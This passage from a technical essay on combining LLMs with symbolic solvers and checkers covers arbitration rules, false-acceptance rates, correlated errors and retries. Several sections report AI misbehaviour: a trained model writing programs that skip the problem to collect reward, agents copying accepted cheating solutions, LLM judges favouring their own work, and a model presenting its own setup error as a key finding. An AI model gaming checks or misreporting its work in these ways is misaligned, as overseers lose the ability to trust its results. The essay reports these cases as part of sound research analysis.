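*Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) lists what the module considers: the fast solver's answer and its confidence, the time and other resources available, the resources the slow solver would need, and the expected reward from each solver. In *Fast and Slow Planning* (2023), the decision has two stages. The module first makes a quick judgement of whether the fast answer is good enough. If not, it compares the expected rewards and calls the slow solver only if the improvement justifies the cost. In a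 simplified form, the second test is

(*p*<sub>slow</sub> − *p*<sub>fast</sub>) × *V* > *c*

where *p* is each solver's chance of being right, *V* is the value of a right answer and *c* is the extra cost of the slow solver. Suppose the fast solver has a 90% chance of being right, the slow one 99%, and running the slow one costs 2 units. For a roasting time worth 10 units, the expected gain is only 0.9, so the module accepts the fast answer. For an allergy question worth 1,000 units, the gain is 90, so it calls the slow solver.

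The rule depends heavily on the estimate of *p*<sub>fast</sub>. If the LLM is certain that the satay is safe and the module uses that certainty as its estimate, the rule gives no reason to call the slow solver, even when the question concerns an allergy. The slow solver may also perform worse than the fast one. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) explicitly allows for this on some tasks, especially after the fast solver has gained experience.

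Checking the answer is safer than checking the solver's confidence. Yan, Fabiano and Abate (2026), in *Dual Process Motion Planning*, use SOFAI to plan routes around obstacles in two-dimensional simulations. A neural network proposes a route, and a program checks whether it reaches the goal without a collision. If the route fails and there is enough time for a problem of that difficulty, the system calls a conventional planner. It saves the planner's successful routes and uses them to retrain the network, which should reduce how often it needs the planner.

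If the planner also fails, the system returns the network's best proposed route, even though that route has already failed the check. LLM-Modulo would return nothing in that case.

*A Neurosymbolic Fast and Slow Architecture for Graph Coloring* (2024) uses an LLM as the fast solver and a symbolic program as the slow one. It reports that the combination solved more graph-colouring problems than symbolic solvers alone, and in less time. A symbolic solver that searches exhaustively can fail on such problems only by running out of time or memory, so the higher success rate probably comes from the time saved.

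The best-known LLM version, SOFAI-LM, doesn't have a symbolic solver at all. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used a small ordinary LLM as the fast solver and a small reasoning model as the slow one. After each attempt, a program scores the answer. In graph colouring, the score is the share of connected pairs that have different colours. If the score is below 100%, the LLM gets a list of its mistakes and tries again, up to 15 times. The reasoning model takes over if the LLM runs out of attempts or stops improving. The percentages solved were:

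| Task | Reasoning model alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring graphs with 25 points | 2 | 42 |
| Fixing Python programs | 37 | 70 |
| Fixing C++ programs | 40 | 73 |

These gains are stronger evidence about feedback than about override. In graph colouring, the reasoning model solved almost nothing by itself, so nearly all of the 42% probably came from the LLM's repeated attempts. When run alone, the reasoning model also had no feedback from the scoring program. Both models had only about 8 billion parameters. An ordinary solver can colour a graph of 25 points almost instantly.

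The experiments also varied the information given to the second solver. In graph colouring, the reasoning model did best when it was given only the original problem. In debugging, it did better when it was also given the LLM's failed attempts. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a failed program is useful because it needs only a local repair, whereas a bad colouring may have to be redone from the start.

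### Which answer to trust when they disagree

Suppose both levels answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a dish is suitable for tonight's guests. The rules are right with probability *r* and the LLM with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. The two answers differ only when exactly one of them is right. The rules alone are right with probability *r*(1 − *m*), and the LLM alone is right with probability (1 − *r*)*m*. If they disagree, the chance that the rules are right is therefore

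*r*(1 − *m*) / [*r*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *r*)*m*]

With rules that are right 95% of the time and an LLM that is right 85% of the time, this is 0.1425/(0.1425 + 0.0425), or 77%. If the rules stay the same and the LLM improves, the results are:

| LLM's accuracy | Questions on which they disagree | Disagreements in which the rules are right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32.0% | 89% |
| 85% | 18.5% | 77% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
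| 97% | 7.7% | 37% |
| 99% | 5.9% | 16% |

The rules are as accurate in the last row as in the first. As the LLM makes fewer mistakes, a larger share of the remaining disagreements comes from mistakes in the rules. A system that always follows the rules over the LLM will stay at 95% accuracy however good the LLM becomes. The system should therefore give fallible rules less weight as the LLM improves.

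In practice the errors may not be independent, especially if an LLM wrote the rules. This changes the percentages but not which side is right more often when they disagree. If the rules are right with probability *r*, the LLM with probability *m*, and both with probability *b*, then only the rules are right with probability *r* − *b* and only the LLM with probability *m* − *b*. The difference is *r* − *m*, which doesn't depend on *b*.

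An overall average can still mislead, because the allergy rule may be almost always right while the roasting times from an old manual are often wrong. It is better to keep a separate record for each rule and, where feedback is available, to count how often the rule was right and how often the LLM was right when they disagreed.

When a rule and an LLM disagree, the assistant shouldn't always follow the more accurate one, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose serving an unsafe dish is 100 times as bad as rejecting a safe one. The assistant should then reject any dish with more than a 1 in 101 chance of being unsafe. If the allergy rule rejects a dish and an LLM with 97% accuracy accepts it, the dish has about a 37% chance of being unsafe, assuming safe and unsafe dishes are equally common. That is far above 1 in 101, so the assistant should still reject the dish.

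Some rules also define the right answer. If a shop's policy allows refunds only within 30 days, an LLM that would grant one on day 40 is wrong, however accurate it is on other questions. The top level can still be wrong if its purchase date or its translation of the policy is incorrect, so a conflict with a strong LLM is a good reason to recheck both.

### Letting a solver produce the answer

In the most complete form of replacement, the LLM only translates the question into a formal language, and a solver works out the answer. Yang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describe several early systems of this kind, including three from 2023. Logic-LM and LINC turn a question into logical formulas for a solver. LLM+P turns a planning problem into the standard language of planning programs and passes it to the planner Fast Downward.

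Chain of Code replaces only part of the LLM's reasoning. The LLM writes a program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the lines it can. When a line requires a judgement the interpreter can't make, such as whether a remark is sarcastic, the LLM supplies the result of that line.

Whether full replacement helps depends strongly on the question. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o's step-by-step reasoning with programs that it wrote for a solver. The programs were in Python or in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules. Some prompts included an example in which each sentence of a problem became a line of code. The results were, in percent:

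| Task | Step by step | With a solver | Language and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles, all | 28.2 | 71.7 | Python, one example |
| Logic-grid puzzles, hard | 8.9 | 62.1 | Python, one example |
| Arithmetic with large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 | Prolog, one example |
| School arithmetic | 94.6 | 87.7 | Python, no example |
| Everyday entailment | 81.8 | 27.4 | Prolog, no example |

A logic-grid puzzle gives clues about a row of houses, such as "the person with the cat lives next to the red house", and asks who lives where. Five houses with five features each allow about 25 billion (120<sup>5</sup>) arrangements. The clues are easy to translate for the solver, which can try a possibility and go back if it finds a conflict. He and Wang observed that GPT-4o tended to make deductions from the clues instead of using trial and error.

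In the entailment questions, the LLM has to derive a conclusion from everyday facts. This takes little search but depends on knowledge that people leave unstated. For example, deriving "rabbits eat plants" from "rabbits eat grass" requires the fact that grass is a plant. An LLM reasoning in plain language can use that fact without mentioning it, but a solver can't use it unless the LLM writes it down. He and Wang conclude that solvers help only when a problem has a large search space and requires little implicit reasoning.

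The fall from 81.8% to 27.4% probably exaggerates the solver's disadvantage, because the prompt for those programs contained no example. On the logic-grid puzzles, adding an example to the Prolog prompt raised the score from 28.9% to 58.8%. Even on school arithmetic, using a solver raised the score of the weaker CodeLlama-13B from 22.1% to 38.9%. That fits the lesson about disagreements, since a weak LLM makes more errors that the solver can prevent.

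GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current LLMs are much better at such puzzles. Researchers can also train an LLM to use a solver well instead of relying on an example in the prompt. In *SAT-RL*, Jialiang Sun and Meel (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, first to imitate 1,260 worked examples of solver programs. The model then practised on puzzles about whether a list of constraints can all hold, and was rewarded for right answers, for programs that ran, and for formulas that a solver found equivalent to the correct ones.

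On new puzzles of the same kind, the original Qwen model scored 14.1%, largely because most of its answers were in the wrong format. Its accuracy rose to 70.0% after the first stage and 97.2% after the second, compared with 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna. On 1,901 puzzles of other kinds, training raised its score from 33.9% to 59.9%, still below Claude Sonnet 5's 72.5%. A small LLM with a solver can therefore beat a much stronger LLM on the kind of puzzle it was trained on without beating it on other kinds.

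Without the reward for equivalent formulas, the model sometimes wrote a program that loaded the solver and printed a message without stating the problem, which was enough to earn the reward for a program that ran. Accuracy fell to 91.2%, and the share of formulas equivalent to the true ones fell from 94.0% to 80.6%. So more than 10% of the answers were right even though the formula was wrong, and an explanation based on that formula would have been wrong too. A wrong formula can easily give the right answer when the only possible answers are yes and no.

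### Abstaining, asking a person or showing both answers

The top level doesn't have to choose a winner. It can decline to answer, and the SAT-RL reward shows how to set a threshold for this. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question costs slightly more than 1. If a wrong answer costs λ points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

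*p* − (1 − *p*)λ > 0, or *p* > λ/(1 + λ)

With λ just above 1, the model should answer when it is a little more than 50% sure, and with λ = 9, only when it is more than 90% sure. In the earlier example, where the rules are right in 77% of disagreements, a system should follow the rules at the lower threshold and abstain at the higher one. Abstaining does little harm if the host can pick another dish, but it doesn't help someone who needs a roasting time while the meat is in the oven.

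Asking a person to settle disagreements between the rules and the LLM works well because most mistakes occur where the two disagree. If the rules are 95% accurate and the LLM is 85% accurate, they disagree on 18.5% of questions. If the person settles all of those correctly, mistakes remain only on the 0.75% of questions that both get wrong. With a 97% accurate LLM, the person has to settle only 7.7% of questions, and the remaining mistakes fall to 0.15%. These figures again assume independent errors. If the LLM wrote the rules, the two will make more of the same mistakes, which the person won't be asked about because they don't produce disagreements.

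The question to the person should be as specific as possible. "Does this satay sauce contain peanuts?" is easier to answer than "Is this menu safe?", and the assistant can add the answer to its records. The assistant also needs a default in case nobody replies. For an allergy, the default should be to exclude the dish.

Showing both answers works when the user can judge between them. The assistant could show 90 minutes from the old oven's manual and 75 from the LLM, and the host could start checking the meat with a thermometer after 75. The message should name the source of each figure, since the host may know that the manual is out of date. Showing both answers would be a poor way to handle the peanut allergy, because a busy host might read only the first. It also doesn't help a household robot working alone, which has to wait, ask for help or choose an action it can undo.

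## How reliable the combined system is, and what makes it more so

Users of a combined system normally see only the answers that have passed the check. How far they can trust those answers depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as the quality of the checker, because a checker that is reliable on easy questions can be misleading on hard ones.

### How many accepted answers are correct?

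The calculation needs three numbers:

- *p*, the share of the LLM's answers that are right
- *t*, the share of right answers that the system accepts
- *f*, the share of wrong answers that the system accepts

Researchers usually call *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) does. Here *t* and *f* describe the whole process from the LLM's sentence to the verdict, so *f* can be high even with a perfect solver if the translation is unfaithful or the specification omits a requirement.

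Of all the LLM's answers, a share *pt* are right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are correct is therefore

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If an LLM gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, a system with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1 accepts 630 of the right answers and 30 of the 300 wrong ones, so 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If the LLM gets only 50 of 1,000 harder questions right, the same system accepts 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the accepted answers are correct.

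A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *t*/*f*, which is 9 here. Odds of 7 to 3 become 21 to 1, but odds of 1 to 19 only become 9 to 19.

A published error rate therefore applies only to a similar mix of correct and wrong answers. In tests where two thirds of the answers were correct, about one in 18 of those accepted by ARc, Amazon's policy checker, was wrong. If a chatbot got only 20% of its answers right and ARc's *t* and *f* stayed the same, about a third of the accepted answers would be wrong.

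When *t* is low, the user mainly loses good answers, and the loss is greatest when there is only one attempt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed an agent that repairs software and an LLM that judged its repairs. With one attempt per problem, the agent fixed 32.5% of the problems without the judge and 25.1% with it, because the judge rejected some correct repairs.

### Retrying with a fallible checker

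Suppose the top level keeps asking until it accepts an answer, and each attempt is independent of the others. The system accepts any one attempt with probability *s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*. The first accepted answer is right with probability *pt*/*s*, whether it comes on the first attempt or the fiftieth. As Iyengar's formula puts it, the chance of ending up with a right answer within *N* attempts is

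(*pt*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>)

More attempts raise only the second factor, the chance that the system accepts an answer. On a hard question with *p* = 0.05, ten attempts instead of one raise the chance of a right answer from 4.5% to 25%, and the chance of a wrong one from 9.5% to 53%.

Although retrying leaves the share unchanged for each question, it lowers the share over a mixture of questions. The system accepts answers to most of the easy questions early, so the later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Here are the results for 50 easy questions (*p* = 0.7) and 50 hard ones (*p* = 0.05), again with *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1:

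| Attempts allowed | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Correct share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 6 | 60 | 84% |
| 2 | 46 | 11 | 43 | 81% |
| 10 | 60 | 29 | 11 | 68% |

The decline is steeper if we look at each attempt separately. An answer that passes on the first attempt has an 84% chance of being right, compared with 73% on the second, 59% on the third and 46% on the fourth. Each rejection is evidence that the question is hard, so the top level should trust a late pass less than an early one.

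With feedback, *p* may rise from round to round, but the feedback can only cover faults that the checker detects. Even after the LLM repairs all of those, the answer may still contain faults that the checker misses.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on short programming tasks in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (originally titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*). Two standard collections of tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, come with a few tests for each task, and later versions add many more. They used the original tests as the checker and the expanded sets to find out which accepted programs were correct.

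Among programs that passed the short tests, those from weaker models failed the long tests more often. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's unchecked programs, so even unlimited attempts could not make those models as accurate as GPT-4o was with one attempt.

The team also gave each right program 1 point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that experiment, even though the attempts themselves lost no points. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

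The models in that experiment are old, but *f* doesn't disappear with better models. Iyengar calculated *f* for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones are presumably subtle and missed by short tests.

This is compatible with the finding that weaker models' accepted programs are worse. Suppose a weak model gets 10% of programs right, a strong one gets 90% right, and the tests accept every correct program. With Iyengar's two values of *f*, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. (Stroebl and colleagues mostly use "false positive rate" for the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which causes some confusion here.) In practice, a value of *f* measured with one LLM doesn't apply to its successor.

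More recent work looks at how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. In *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026), the best results came from using a related model's past success rates to pick the problems most worth another try. On the hardest set of problems, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The gain remained when the checker wrongly rejected 20% of right answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

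The acceptance formula suggests why such a small *f* matters so much. If *p* is 5% and *t* is 0.9, an *f* of 4.7% is enough to make half of the accepted answers wrong. Bae therefore concludes that *f* must be well below the model's success rate.

Unlike most checkers, proof assistants have an *f* close to zero, provided the formal statement is right. When *f* = 0, every accepted answer is correct however small *p* is, so an LLM can try a hard theorem thousands of times without making the accepted proofs less reliable.

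### Errors that the LLM and the checker share

The value of *f* depends on where the rules come from. Suppose the LLM wrongly treats satay sauce as made from sunflower seeds instead of peanuts. It proposes satay, which is missing from the recipe file, so the assistant gets the ingredients from the same LLM. The new entry lists sunflower seeds, so the peanut rule finds no violation and the assistant accepts the dish. The check could not have caught this mistake, even though the rule matcher worked correctly.

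If 44% of the LLM's wrong answers rest on beliefs that also shaped the rules or the translation, and all of these pass, while the rest pass 10% of the time as before, then *f* = 0.44 + 0.56 × 0.1, or about 0.5. With *p* = 0.7 and *t* = 0.9, the correct share of accepted answers falls from 95% to

0.63 / (0.63 + 0.15) = 81%

Nearly one in five accepted answers is now wrong, up from one in 22. On the hard questions, where *p* = 0.05, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 32% to 9%.

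Using a different LLM for the rules helps less than one might hope, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models and mostly with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

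Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies did. Pairs of accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. The errors of two strong LLMs are therefore less independent than the models' separate origins suggest.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The correlation between two human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

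Shared errors also make a panel of LLM judges less reliable. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of wrong answers, and the majority decides. The panel accepts 2.8% of wrong answers if the judges' errors are independent, but 10% if the judges always agree.

Iyengar tested this using published verdicts from eight LLM judges. On the MATH-500 mathematics problems, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The ratio *t*/*f* fell from 1.84 to 1.79, so a pass became slightly weaker evidence that an answer was right.

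The extra verdicts did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where they cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 percentage points. A designer has to measure whether more judges help on a particular kind of question.

An LLM acting as a judge may also favour its own work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a study of 20 models in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more so.

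*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake from an earlier round of Epoch's tests that self-review would probably miss. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone checking the report needs to know what token limit the experiment should have had, and the model that set the wrong limit is a poor source for that.

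### When an LLM writes the checker

An LLM that writes a checking program can build its own assumptions into it, even though the program itself has no preference for its own work. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write checkers for 222 tasks, such as changing a customer's booking or repairing a program. Each model saw only the instructions and the working environment. The team then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden test cases, including unusual but valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool a checker.

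Depending on the model, the checkers accepted between 21% and 70% of valid solutions and rejected between 79% and 96% of invalid ones. The best model overall, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67% of valid solutions (*t* = 0.67) and 5% of invalid ones (*f* = 0.05).

Those averages make the typical checker look stricter and more useful than it was. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, about nine in ten wrongly rejected solutions came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. Such a checker has an *f* of zero but is worthless, so a low *f* means little without a measurement of *t*.

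One banking task let the agent look up a customer's past disputes, which changes nothing in the account. The list of permitted operations in GPT-6 Astra's checker left out this lookup, so the checker treated it as an unauthorized change and rejected all nine valid solutions. The model had tested the checker on its own sample solution, but that sample also left out the lookup. The sample failed for another reason, and the model submitted the checker although it had not accepted a complete solution in testing.

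A checker's success on examples from its author is therefore weak evidence that it works. A better test includes at least one complete solution known to be right and several solutions that reach the goal in different ways.

### Passing the check without doing the task

People leave requirements out of specifications too. One HumanEval task is to write a program that returns only the positive numbers from a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that also converted decimals to whole numbers, so 2.5 would become 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

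Official checkers can also have bugs. Before their experiment, Yin and colleagues examined the checkers that came with 267 tasks and discarded 45 tasks because of defects. In 35 of these, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

A gap in the specification does more damage once a model trains against the checker, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts. Suppose the kitchen assistant accepts any dish whose ingredients it doesn't know. An LLM can then pass by calling its proposal "chicken with house sauce". If 50 of 1,000 answers to hard requests are right, 95 use this trick, and the other 855 are wrong in ways the checker detects, then with *t* = 0.9 the checker accepts 45 right answers and 95 tricks, so *f* is 95/950, or 0.1.

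Now suppose the LLM is trained to imitate its accepted answers and does so perfectly. Of its next 1,000 answers, 321 are right and 679 use the trick. The checker accepts 97% of them, up from 14%, though only a third are right. *f* has risen from 0.1 to 1 because every wrong answer now uses the trick, which the checker accepts. Real training is less exact, but it can still raise *f* well above the value measured beforehand.

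Models do learn such shortcuts. Sun and Meel's small model, for example, learned to write programs that never stated the problem. A designer can look for shortcuts by withholding some checks from training and comparing pass rates. If the LLM passes the checks used in training far more often than the withheld ones, it has probably learned to satisfy the checker without learning the task.

Shortcuts can also spread without training. EconoTimes' *Harvard Job-Market Paper Finds AI Agents Copy Accepted Cheating Solutions at 94%* (2026) describes experiments by Sumer Vaid with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. After seeing a cheating solution that had been accepted, 94% of the agents copied it, and the behaviour continued on new problems. If a system shows its LLM earlier successes as examples, as Yuan and colleagues' rule writer does, one wrongly accepted solution could lead to many more.

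### What each safeguard fixes

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Small trusted checker | Bugs in the program that gives the verdict | Wrong translations and specifications |
| Certificates | Dependence on a large, complicated solver | Wrong translations and specifications |
| Rules from a separate source | Mistakes that the answer and the rules share | Mistakes in the new source |
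| Planted errors | Uncertainty about *f* | Kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant |
| Human review of the specification | Missing or misstated requirements | Requirements that the reviewers overlook too |
| Abstention | Wrong answers to hard questions | Confident mistakes, and some lost right answers |

The largest source of false acceptances deserves attention first. If 3% of wrong answers pass because of translation errors, 2% because of errors in the specification and 0.001% because of a bug in the solver, replacing the solver will make no noticeable difference. The round trips and agreement between several translators described earlier can reduce the false acceptances caused by translation errors.

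A certificate is evidence, supplied with a verdict, that a simpler program can verify. If a solver finds a menu that meets every requirement, the menu is its own certificate. If the solver reports that no such menu exists, it needs to supply a proof. Many solvers can write one, and a much smaller program can check each step. The solver can be as complicated as it needs to be to run fast, since nobody has to trust it. Rubinstein's use of a second kernel on the Riemann proof follows the same principle.

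Separately sourced rules address the satay mistake. The manufacturer's ingredient list has errors, but they aren't particularly related to the LLM's errors. A rule from an imperfect independent source can therefore catch more of the LLM's mistakes than a slightly more accurate rule that the LLM wrote itself. But the rule isn't truly independent if an LLM reads the manufacturer's label and enters the result, because the LLM can repeat its mistake about satay in the process.

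People who review a specification usually find gaps more easily by considering examples than by reading formulas. For a dinner specification, they could look for a meal that meets every written requirement but would still upset a guest. A prawn curry would show that someone forgot to include a guest's shellfish allergy.

Abstention changes *p* rather than *f*, by keeping hard questions out of those the system answers. Limiting the number of attempts is a simple form of abstention. In the table for the 100 mixed questions, stopping after two attempts instead of ten loses 14 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least as much harm as a right one does good. The top level can also abstain on kinds of question that the LLM has often got wrong.

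### How many tests does a checker need?

To estimate *f*, the testers need answers they know are wrong. They can make these by planting errors, for instance by swapping one forbidden ingredient into each of several menus known to be safe. The share of spoiled menus that the assistant accepts is an estimate of *f*.

If *f* were 1%, the chance that a checker would reject all of *n* wrong answers would be 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, provided the answers are independent. This drops below 5% when

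*n* > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

So if the checker accepts none of 299 wrong answers, the testers can say with 95% confidence that *f* is below 1%. If it accepts one, they need about 473 in total. A rough rule is to divide 3 by the rate they want to rule out. The last two columns below show the correct share of accepted answers if *f* is exactly at the limit and *t* = 0.9:

| *f* is below | Wrong answers needed, none accepted | Correct share, *p* = 0.7 | Correct share, *p* = 0.05 |
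|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 95% | 32% |
| 1% | 299 | 99.5% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 99.95% | 98% |

Thirty tests may be enough for a checker that handles easy questions. On hard questions, a correct share of 95% requires *f* to be below about 0.25%, and showing that requires testing the checker on roughly 1,200 wrong answers.

Many published tests are much smaller. After people corrected the airline's refund policy, ARc accepted none of the 18 answers it should have rejected, but with so few cases *f* could still be as high as 15%.

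The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the mistakes the checker will face. If all 299 spoiled menus contain a handful of whole peanuts, the test shows almost nothing about whether the checker would catch peanuts in a sauce. Real wrong answers from the LLM make better test cases than planted ones but are harder to collect. An LLM that is right 70% of the time has to produce about 1,000 answers to yield 300 wrong ones, and a person may have to read them all.

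Testers can also check the test cases themselves. Yin and colleagues altered one check in each official checker and required this to change the verdict on at least one test case. For example, if switching off the peanut rule changes no verdict, the test menus don't test that rule.

Measuring *t* requires right answers, which may be easier to collect. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) used 100 valid solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, to set the number of LLM votes needed to reject a proof. The aim was to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs.

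When the LLM voted 16 times on each whole proof, at least two of the 100 valid proofs received 16 votes against them, so no number of votes against a proof was enough to reject it safely. The resulting checker caught none of 58 invalid proofs. The paper's own method has the LLM point to specific errors and then vote 16 times on whether each is serious. This method caught 45 of the 58 invalid proofs and rejected 2 of 50 valid ones. Both methods met the target for valid proofs, but *f* was 100% for the first and 22% for the second. The testers could discover this difference only by trying invalid proofs as well.

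## Whether a separate symbolic level is still needed

Researchers first paired LLMs with solvers largely because LLMs reasoned badly, and that reason has weakened as the models have improved. Whether the top level is still worth having depends on its purpose. The debate often runs together three questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does a symbolic level make more answers right? | Scores with and without it, using current LLMs |
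| Does it give assurance about a single answer? | The soundness of the checker, and the faithfulness of the translation and specification |
| Does it describe the human mind? | Experiments on people |

If an LLM alone got a perfect score on a test, a symbolic level couldn't raise accuracy on that test. But users still couldn't tell from the score whether the next answer is right, and the score would provide little evidence about how people think.

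### Sun's case for keeping the levels apart

In the 2024 paper on the roles of LLMs, Sun asks whether LLMs could eventually capture all symbolic processing, and answers "maybe". Larger models keep making fewer errors, so quantity might make up for quality. As a caution, Sun cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players because they lacked human intuition. Deep Blue later won mainly through computing power.

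Sun would keep a separate symbolic level even if LLMs mastered symbolic processing. One reason is that people want to see how the systems they build work, follow what they do, control them and get explanations from them. Another is that, to work like a mind, a system needs to monitor its own thinking, change its behaviour without extensive retraining, and learn from a single example.

When Tom joins the guest list, the host can add Tom's allergy to the records, where the peanut rule will cover it, or to the LLM's prompt. Neither requires retraining. Sun doesn't accept prompting as true one-shot learning. But a person can also read and edit a sentence in a prompt, so the important difference is what applies it. A rule matcher applies the rule the same way to every dish, while an LLM may apply the sentence a thousand times and then fail to apply it. This supports using a separate program to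 apply the most important rules, but not necessarily moving all explicit knowledge out of the LLM.

The case for separate monitoring is weaker. In Sun's 2025 design, an LLM in the metacognitive subsystem writes the reflections, and another LLM may score the agent's attempts. Those LLMs can make the same mistakes as the LLM they monitor, so a separate subsystem doesn't guarantee an independent check.

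Sun also expects practical benefits for LLMs, such as training each one for a single job and breaking up long sequences that mix reasoning with action. Only experiments can settle these claims about performance.

### Is a reasoning model only well-trained intuition?

Sun responds to the success of reasoning models by arguing that people can train their intuition too, so good performance alone doesn't show that a model is using an explicit process. Even if no score can count against this argument, other evidence might, and Sun's account of intuition suggests what kind.

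Intuition is sensitive to content. Sun cites evidence that LLMs, like people, favour conclusions that sound plausible. He adds that educated people can eliminate this bias, for example when proving theorems. A model that reasoned equally well whether a problem used familiar things or meaningless names would therefore resemble a person reasoning explicitly.

Kambhampati (2024) describes such a test in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* GPT-4 solved about 30% of block-stacking problems, but its performance dropped sharply when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. Ordinary planning programs could still solve the disguised versions easily. Disguised names also made o1-preview worse at recognizing impossible problems. A current model that showed no such drop across many unfamiliar tasks would be evidence against Sun's reply.

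Intuition also needs no step-by-step control, so another test is to stop the model from writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task this OpenAI model can complete with 50% success without a written chain of thought. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. The central estimate is 7.2 hours, but the 95% interval runs from 13 minutes to no upper limit, partly because Astra scores at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so they can't be used to measure the limit of its ability. If the true figure is several hours, something like intuition can do a great deal, but if it is 13 minutes, Astra probably depends on its written steps for longer problems.

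Long division is a standard example of explicit reasoning. If a person's written steps make it explicit, a model's written steps should count too, provided they determine the answer. Sun could answer that each of the model's steps is itself intuitive, but a person doing long division also recalls "seven eights are fifty-six" without working it out.

Sun could also argue that the levels differ in how they represent knowledge. An LLM stores everything in numerical weights, so all its reasoning would be implicit by definition. This defence makes no predictions about test scores, so no score could refute it. The human brain is also a network, so we can't tell from the hardware alone whether a system has an explicit level. Researchers would have to look inside the LLM for states that each stand for one concept and follow the same rules whatever the subject. Finding them would suggest that an explicit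 level can develop inside a single network.

None of these results would show whether people have two levels. That depends on human data, and researchers disagree about how well Clarion fits those data. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* also describes it as unproven that Clarion can connect its symbols to the world robustly and use what it learns flexibly. Even a perfect model of the mind might be a poor design for a checker, because people forget important facts, such as allergies.

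### What models can do without a separate symbolic level

The case against a separate level is that training has already given reasoning models something that works like an explicit level, without anyone designing it by hand. In their chains of thought, these models make plans, backtrack from dead ends and test results. Adding a hand-built level means writing rules, keeping them current and translating every answer, and each task introduces mistakes. A solver can even lower accuracy, as He and Wang found when GPT-4o had to use one for everyday entailment questions.

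In 2024 Kambhampati saw no compelling reason to believe that LLMs could reason or plan, and described what they do as "universal approximate retrieval". Later models have scored higher than the models on which that view was based.

Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% on the law school constraint puzzles by reasoning in ordinary language, so a solver could add almost nothing. But solvers can still help on some puzzles. One enabled Sun and Meel's small model to beat the far more capable Claude Sonnet 5 on the kind of puzzle the small model had trained on.

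A recent result on planning comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to figure out how each one works. According to R&D World, every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize, which runs the test, acknowledges in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to remain more efficient.

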